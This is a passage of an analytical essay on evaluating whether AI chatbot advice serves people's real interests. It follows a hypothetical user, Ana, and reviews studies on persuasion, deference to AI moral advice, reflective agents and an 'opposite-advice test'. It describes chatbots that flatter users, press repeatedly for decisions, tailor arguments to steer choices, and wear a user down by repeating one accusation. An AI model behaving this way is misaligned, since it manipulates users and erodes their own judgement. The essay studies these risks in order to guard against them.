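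The stock experiment supports part of step 4, because the AI moved people towards rankings that the researchers had assigned without regard to merit. But the options were deliberately close, and the tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can shift a choice between similar options. Because it ended shortly after the conversation, it doesn't show whether people would still approve of the choice months later, which an opposite-advice test would have to check.

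### Bad reasons put people off, but good ones add little

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people accept whatever a chatbot tells them by varying the reasons it gave. The 663 participants, all in the UK, considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle who had agreed to pay $200 or to a stranger who would pay $300. An AI always recommended the selfish option. Depending on the group, it gave good reasons, merely restated the dilemma, or gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for too little.

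The absurd reasons backfired, moving people's answers about 7 points away from the advice (initial answers had a standard deviation of about 32 points). This backfiring counts against the idea that an AI can get people to agree with anything. But Landes and colleagues measured the average shift, so the result does not show how many individuals adopted the bad advice. They had not predicted the backfiring and advise caution about it.

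The other groups' results are less reassuring. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points *towards* the recommendation, and adding good reasons did not make it detectably more persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. Kruegel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, likewise found that people followed advice no more readily when it came with an argument. They suggest that advice gives people an easy way to escape a dilemma.

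A check of this kind would protect Ana from a chatbot that told her to move because squirrels had predicted it, but not from the suggestion that she was hiding, which sounds like something a perceptive friend might say. These dilemmas were also hypothetical, whereas Ana would have to live with the result. That might make her examine reasons more carefully, or it might equally make her more relieved to let someone else decide.

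### Friends and parents shape reflection too

Other people have always influenced how Ana reflects. Her mother taught her to value loyalty, a teacher persuaded her that she was clever, and her oldest friend has told her for years that she worries too much. If such influence made her endorsement worthless, none of her decisions would meet the standard, including those she made without a chatbot.

Kanwal and Tran accept that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good. Some evidence also suggests that people respond to advice in much the same way whatever its source. In another of their experiments, Landes and colleagues told some participants that a piece of advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human philosopher. People trusted the philosopher more but followed both equally. Kruegel and colleagues also found that reasons made no difference when they attributed the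 advice to a moral adviser. But these experiments changed only the stated source of the advice, so they don't show that a chatbot has the same influence as a longtime friend.

The comparison with upbringing shows that influence alone cannot disqualify a verdict, but we still discount some verdicts because of how a person's upbringing shaped them. Suppose a woman's parents taught her that wives should not work, and she sincerely endorses turning down a job she would have loved. Most people would hesitate to conclude from her endorsement that turning it down was good for her. Perhaps parental influence has always posed this problem for reflective endorsement, and chatbots only make it more obvious.

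A chatbot also differs from a friend in ways that matter to an evaluator. Ana's friends disagree with one another, so while one tells her to be brave, another may ask who will look after her mother. Millions of people can use the same chatbot, and if it tends to describe family ties as timidity, it will push many of them in the same direction. Its developers may also retrain it every few months to make people more pleased with its advice, which doesn't happen to Ana's friends. And if a friend's encouragement turns out badly, the friend will hear about it for years, while a chatbot faces no such consequence.

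The comparison still helps an evaluator decide how much influence is too much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor. For Ana, the baseline could be an evening with a sensible friend who knows the same facts. The objection is much weaker if the chatbot changes people's priorities about as much as such a friend would, but the fact that friends also influence people does little to excuse a chatbot that changes those priorities three times as much.

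### Approving of how a priority arose

Ana could also judge the influence itself. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that a person's autonomy depends on how their desires developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The person must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception and free of influences that prevent them from reflecting properly.

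For AI advice, this would mean asking Ana to endorse both her decision and how she came to favour it. The evaluator could show her that the chatbot brought up "hiding" eleven times and that she rejected the idea the first four times. She might say that she needed to hear it that often, or that she was tired and gave in. In the second case, her approval of the move should count for less. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call people's views about how their preferences form *preference-change preferences*, and argue that these matter even when people are content with the preferences they end up with.

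The chatbot may have shaped these views as well. It could have told Ana that growth always feels like pressure and that people who resent her independence will call that pressure manipulation. She would then read the transcript and approve of everything in it. To rule this out, the evaluator could ask whether she endorses how she came to hold her views about pressure, but the chatbot may have influenced that answer too, and the same problem could arise with every further question.

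Franklin and colleagues describe a similar circularity in full-information accounts and other theories that rely on idealised preferences. People have preferences about whether ideal conditions reveal what they really want. Some people feel most themselves when they are emotional, and might not accept that what they would choose when calm and well informed is what they really want.

Christman's last condition stops the regress because it depends on whether something was in fact impairing the person's reflection, not on another endorsement. But somebody other than Ana may have to decide what counts as an impairment. That is easy if the chatbot kept her up until four in the morning, and much harder if it was just very encouraging.

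The regress may also be less of a problem in practice. To survive several rounds of questions, a chatbot's influence would have to reach Ana's view of the job, her view of persuasion and her view of how she came to think about persuasion that way. Few conversations about a job offer are likely to influence someone that broadly, although two years of daily conversations with the same chatbot might. Asking about the process once or twice should therefore reveal some bad influence, though it can't reveal all of it.

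People may also disapprove of an influence yet keep the belief it gave them, as the trial of warning labels suggests. If Ana says that the chatbot manipulated her but that moving was still right, the evaluator should not record a plain endorsement. She may have found better reasons since, or just got used to the conclusion.

### Judging by the self before the advice

The most direct answer to the objection is to use the priorities Ana had before the conversation. The chatbot could not have shaped those unless she had consulted it before. In the two-option example, this rule gives recasting a score of 40, and the chatbot is no longer rewarded for changing her.

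Carroll and colleagues show that the rule does not remove every incentive to change people. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that went by his original priorities would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he became. The rule can also hold people to priorities they would be better off without. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot goes by Charlie's original priorities, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would eventually have questioned them himself.

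One compromise is the default recommended earlier, which keeps Ana's values from March but adds better information. To guard against the chatbot's influence, the evaluator has to use the values she held before the conversation, not those she held later that evening. Ana can still learn a good deal under this compromise. If she finds out that her sister would welcome a paid carer, she can change her mind about moving without changing what she cares about.

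But people also learn what to care about. Suppose the chatbot had asked Ana one good question, about what she would like to be doing at fifty, instead of telling her she was hiding. She thinks about it for a long time and realises she has been living by her mother's idea of a good life. She starts to care more about her work, decides to move and is still glad six months later. The move scores 40 by her old priorities, as it did when the chatbot wore her down. Most people would call this learning, and would be sorry if a rule based on her earlier priorities had prevented it.

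Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. Changing the story but not the mathematics can make the AI's influence look desirable instead of sinister, so the numbers alone may not show which scoring rule is right. An evaluator with only Ana's ratings from before and after the conversation could not tell the good question from the repeated accusation, and would have to read what the chatbot said to her.

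## Keeping the reflection independent of the adviser

Reading the transcript helps an evaluator understand how Ana came to her decision, but by then Ana has already taken in what the chatbot said. It is better for her to do some of her reflection with little involvement from the chatbot. She can write down what matters to her before the conversation, think without the chatbot afterwards, talk to somebody else, and learn how the chatbot produced its advice. None of this makes her fully independent of the chatbot, because she will still remember the conversation.

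### Writing criteria before the advice

Before opening the chatbot, Ana lists what she wants from the decision, how much each item matters, and what would make an option unacceptable. She might write that she wants harder work, that she wants to see her mother at least twice a month, and that she won't break her promise to her sister. After deciding, she compares the decision with the list.

The comparison can reveal a change in priorities that she would otherwise miss. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that people must at least be able to notice a change in their values, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was skewed for or against it. The writers' own opinions shifted in the direction of the skew. Only 10%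 noticed the skew when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

The list can only protect what Ana thinks to put on it. She barely mentioned her promise when she talked to the chatbot, so she could leave it off the list too. Vague entries don't help much, since a chatbot could easily persuade her that "a fuller life" means moving. And if she has used the chatbot before, some of her criteria may have come from it.

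A decision that departs from the list isn't necessarily a mistake, since Ana may have learned something from the conversation. She should therefore explain each departure in her own words, and the evaluator should check her explanation against the transcript.

### Thinking without the AI

Ana then closes the chatbot and writes out the case for each option from memory. If she can't reconstruct the argument that persuaded her, she was probably relying on its fluency. But this exercise won't detect ideas she has fully absorbed. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study by Vicente and Matute in which people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error without it.

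Thinking alone can also strengthen whatever view a person already holds. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before they discussed a public policy in groups of three. Some wrote down their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others explored the same points with an AI instructed to stay neutral. The rest watched an unrelated video.

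Those who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video (by 0.14 standard deviations), even though they were asked to consider the other side. Those who talked to the AI reported more empathy with opponents than those who wrote alone. During the seven minutes, 30% of the AI group changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of the video group.

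By the end of the group discussion, the amount and direction of people's opinion change did not differ much between the three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer anyone. That seems fair for these policies, but every participant had just talked to two other people, and most groups included someone who disagreed. Ana might go straight from the chatbot to signing a contract, without a discussion like that in between.

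### Asking somebody else

A friend who knows Ana may bring up her sister even if neither Ana nor the chatbot has. But the friend may also want her to stay for selfish reasons. And if Ana begins by repeating the chatbot's idea that she has been hiding from life, they may spend the whole evening discussing it. She should describe the options and let her friend respond before she reveals what the chatbot recommended.

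Buijsman and colleagues recommend a similar separation between people and AI systems. They cite a breast-screening trial in which a radiologist and an AI examined each scan independently, and patients went for further tests if either raised a concern. This saved work and detected more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists. Ana could likewise take more time if either her friend or the chatbot raised a serious objection, although there is no follow-up test for a friend's worry about her character as there is for a suspicious scan.

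A second AI is available at midnight and has no stake in keeping Ana nearby, but it may share the first AI's tendencies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

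*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) finds that the evidence is weak. The original researchers compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ more, and they collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues did find that 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models compared time to a river, but the remaining answers varied widely, and most other topics they tested produced more variety.

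*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and style. Across model releases from 2024 to 2026, differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, so models aren't simply becoming more alike. But the paper also concludes that current models "say similar things in different words". This could easily mislead Ana, because a second chatbot that also recommended moving, but worded its advice differently, would seem more independent than it was.

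These studies didn't test personal advice, so an evaluator should check how much two models agree on it. They could give both models 100 descriptions of people with job offers, then the same descriptions with the people's priorities reversed. If both models recommend moving in about 90 cases each time, the second model's agreement gives Ana almost no information, since she would probably have received it whatever her priorities were. The second model also shouldn't see her conversation with the first.

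### When an AI leads the reflection

Designers can also instruct an AI to help Ana think without advising her. Serena Soh and colleagues tested such an agent in a randomised trial reported in 2026. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions on a form. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with 277 people from across the United States, of whom 224 finished.

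In the larger study, people who had talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than people who had used the form. The differences were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.04 to 0.08. The agent's users also became more flexible about their careers and, a month later, had explored more options. Someone with a bad plan might be better off doubting it, so these results don't show which group would endorse its decisions more.

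*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) then classified all 17,930 turns of the conversations to see whether the agent had followed its instructions. In the larger study, the designers had told it to keep replies to one or two sentences, not to be "overly agreeable", and to ask "gently challenging" questions. It kept to the length limit in 72% of its replies, but it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in only 1.2%. More than half of the participants finished all four days without being challenged.

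The students' agent was not instructed to challenge anyone, and it did so in 1.1% of its turns. The instruction in the other study therefore seems to have made no difference, although the two studies also involved different people. Human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but the agent rarely said anything that resembled one.

The designers had also told the agent to get people to settle on a goal, an obstacle, a strategy and a set of steps. It asked each participant roughly ten times for a decision. In 15.3% of the 1,145 answers, people didn't choose, often because they wanted to combine the options or didn't know. The agent then almost always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment. Nepal and colleagues rated how certain people sounded on a five-point scale, and these commitments averaged 3.82, about half a point below the others.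 The form, by contrast, asked each question once and accepted whatever people wrote.

The more often the agent asked people to decide, the more doubt they had at the end of the study. Among the 107 participants with complete data, each additional standard deviation of requests was associated with 0.25 standard deviations more doubt, after adjusting for age, gender and doubt at the start. This was the only one of 32 associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it fell to 0.13 when Nepal and colleagues left out the planning day. Indecisive people may have prompted more requests and also been more likely to end up doubtful, so the study doesn't prove that the requests caused the doubt. The amount of praise people received had no detectable link to any outcome.

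This pressure matters for Ana because her best answer may be one that such an agent won't accept. If it asked whether she wanted to move or stay, she might say "a bit of both", and that could lead her to think of a later start date. If the agent then immediately asked which option felt right, she might choose to move without much conviction. Nepal and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask for each decision only once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking someone to choose.

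The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares an AI that encourages reflection with one that simply answers, using results from 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no AI, and another could click to consult Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send it at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but the researchers had instructed the AI to ask questions instead of giving answers.

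The compulsory AI without the reflective instructions reduced outcome bias. Participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport by the route that made fewer drivers late. Without AI, they were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time if they read that their passenger had missed the flight. With this AI, the gap was 10 points. The AI also reduced the influence of money already spent from 29 points to 16, but it made people more likely to fall for a sales trick in which the seller adds a poor option to make an expensive one look better.

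The reflective AI did not significantly reduce any of the four biases that BIT tested. Its only effect significant at the 5% level was on a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five. Participants considered one case where someone diverts a train and another where someone pushes a man in front of it. The gap between their answers to the two cases was about 14 points smaller with the reflective AI. BIT suggests that the AI made people more consistent, but also notes that there are moral reasons to treat pushing a man differently from diverting a train.

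Neither kind of AI detectably affected how people then solved similar problems alone. The results are also uncertain because only 65% of those assigned to the reflective AI finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this drop-out could have greatly exaggerated some of its results or reversed their direction.

In the taxi experiment, the AI could point to a route that was better on the figures. No such figures exist for Ana's decision to move, so an evaluator can't use the taxi result to justify letting an AI help her judge that decision after the firm collapses. An AI could safely remind her that she could not have foreseen the collapse, as long as it left her to decide whether moving was right.

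### Explaining how the advice was produced

Ana can also judge the recommendation again after learning how the chatbot arrived at it. The evaluator could tell her which facts the chatbot had and lacked, how often it repeated each argument, and whether the company trained it on users' ratings. If she then withdraws her approval, that approval probably depended on something she didn't know. If she still approves, the evaluator learns less, because the trial of warning labels suggests that people can lose trust in a chatbot and keep the opinion it encouraged.

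The evaluator should describe what the chatbot did, not just what its designers intended. Users who read the career agent's instructions would reasonably assume it had challenged their thinking, when it most likely never had. A more useful disclosure would tell Ana that the chatbot gave nine reasons for moving and two for staying.

An evaluator can also resubmit Ana's description to the chatbot with one change. Suppose the chatbot recommends moving in 18 of 20 runs with her original description, but in only 5 of 20 when the description opens with her promise to her sister. Ana would then know that the advice depended heavily on something she had hardly mentioned.

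Buijsman and colleagues propose similar warnings for particular cases. One of their examples is a system that predicts opioid addiction from a patient's purchases, which may include painkillers for a pet. They suggest a separate alert that points out prescriptions from vets, so that the doctor knows not to take the prediction at face value. For Ana, a note above the recommendation might warn that the chatbot has no information about her family. Buijsman and colleagues expect such warnings to help but acknowledge that there is little evidence yet.

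A company can't disclose an influence that nobody has noticed. It may not even know why its model tends to describe family dinners as timidity.

### Building safeguards into the product

Most people won't have an evaluator, so the chatbot's design has to provide some of the protection. Buijsman and colleagues recommend *positive friction*, which means deliberately slowing people down at points where they should think. A chatbot could ask Ana which option she favours, and why, before showing its own recommendation. They say researchers still need to test how well friction supports reflection. BIT's experiment suggests one drawback, since far more people gave up when they had to consult the AI. Ana could switch to a chatbot that required less effort.

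Buijsman and colleagues also want AI systems to adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the system's values. This could help someone whose culture the developers neglected. But tailoring can also make an AI more persuasive, as it did in the stock-ranking experiment. A chatbot that knows Ana values courage can help her act on that value, or it can describe whatever it recommends as courageous. Adapting to her values protects her only if the chatbot adapts its recommendations as well as its arguments.

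*Reflective Agency*, which examines six AI journaling apps, warns that automating too much of a person's reflection can erode their agency. A chatbot that wrote Ana's reasons for her would be an obvious example. But the career agent pressed people to decide even though it almost never answered questions for them, so designers have to watch for pressure as well as automation.

### The opposite-advice test

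Ana might pass every check so far even if she would have endorsed staying just as warmly had the chatbot argued for staying. An *opposite-advice test* measures how common this is. The evaluator randomly divides people facing a similar choice into two groups, and the chatbot steers one group towards option A and the other towards option B. After informed reflection, everyone says whether they endorse the choice they made.

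Suppose 70% of people steered towards A choose A, compared with 30% of those steered towards B, and 90% of each group endorse their own choice. These invented figures are enough to work out how many people would endorse either option.

1. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so each group shows roughly what the other would have done with the opposite advice.
2. In the group steered towards B, 30% choose A anyway. If nobody reacts against the steer, these people would choose A whatever the advice. Likewise, 30% of the group steered towards A choose B, and would do so whatever the advice.
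3. The remaining 40% are *movable*, meaning that they choose whichever option the chatbot recommends.
4. Among people steered towards A, 10% do not endorse their choice. Even if all of them are movable, at least 30 of the 40 points would endorse A.
5. By the same reasoning, at least 30 of the 40 points would endorse B if the chatbot steered them towards B.
6. The 10 points who fail to endorse A and the 10 who fail to endorse B could be entirely different people. That leaves at least 40 − 10 − 10 = 20 points, or half of the movable users, who would endorse whichever option the chatbot steered them to.

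This is a minimum, and the true figure could be as high as 40. If some people react against the steer, more than 40% must follow it to produce the same gap, so the minimum of 20 still holds. With 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the minimum is about 12 to 28, assuming people endorse both options equally often.

An evaluator can often raise the minimum by leaving out people who rejected the advice, because movable users always follow it. If 90% of those choosing each option endorse their decision, then 7 points in each group followed the steer without endorsing the result, and the minimum rises to 40 − 7 − 7 = 26. But if overall endorsement were only 80% in each group, the original calculation would give 40 − 20 − 20 = 0, and the test would not show that anyone would endorse both.

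A minimum of 20 people in every 100 may indicate manipulation, or it may mean that many people had two acceptable options, perhaps because the options were on a par. In that case the chatbot did little harm by steering them toward one. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator can give a third random group the same facts without steering them and ask which options they could endorse. If 25% say both, two acceptable options could explain the whole result. If only 5% do, at least 15 people in every 100 would, after being steered, endorse an option they would otherwise have rejected.

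Even then, the chatbot's arguments may not be the reason people endorse the advice, because people tend to like what they have chosen. The evaluator can test this with two more groups, who receive a recommendation for A or for B with no conversation. If about as many people in these groups as in the first ones would endorse whichever option was recommended, the arguments probably added little. If far fewer would, the evaluator should read the conversations to see whether the chatbot misled people or gave them good reasons on each side.

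Ana can't learn from the test whether she is one of the movable users. The test also requires researchers to steer people without regard to what suits them, which would be indefensible for a decision like whether to leave a husband. Researchers should restrict the test to reversible decisions between two reasonable options, tell people beforehand that the direction of the advice may be random, and remind them of this before they commit to a choice.

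### A short protocol

The right amount of protection depends on how serious a mistake would be. A decision is low-stakes if the person can easily undo it within a few weeks, as with starting a new exercise routine. It is high-stakes if it would be hard to undo or could seriously affect someone's health, home or close relationships. In an emergency, people should act first and leave the reflection until later.

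| Stage | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Note the initial lean and the thing that matters most | Record the initial lean, ranked criteria and anything that would rule an option out |
| After the advice | Think for a few minutes with the chatbot closed | Write out both cases without AI, and wait if the deadline allows |
| Second opinion | Optional, and a second AI will do | Talk to a person who hasn't heard the recommendation, and use a second AI mainly to find missing facts |
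| Disclosure | Mention any important fact the chatbot lacked | Explain what it left out, what it repeated and whether small changes alter its advice |
| Verdict | Ask once | Ask before and after disclosure, by the earlier criteria and by present ones |
| Testing the chatbot | Check a sample of conversations for flattery and pressure | Check more conversations, and run an opposite-advice test on similar but reversible decisions |

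If Ana has time for only one of these before a big decision, she should write down her criteria. She can find a friend or read the transcript next week, but once she has heard the advice, she can't record what she wanted without its influence.
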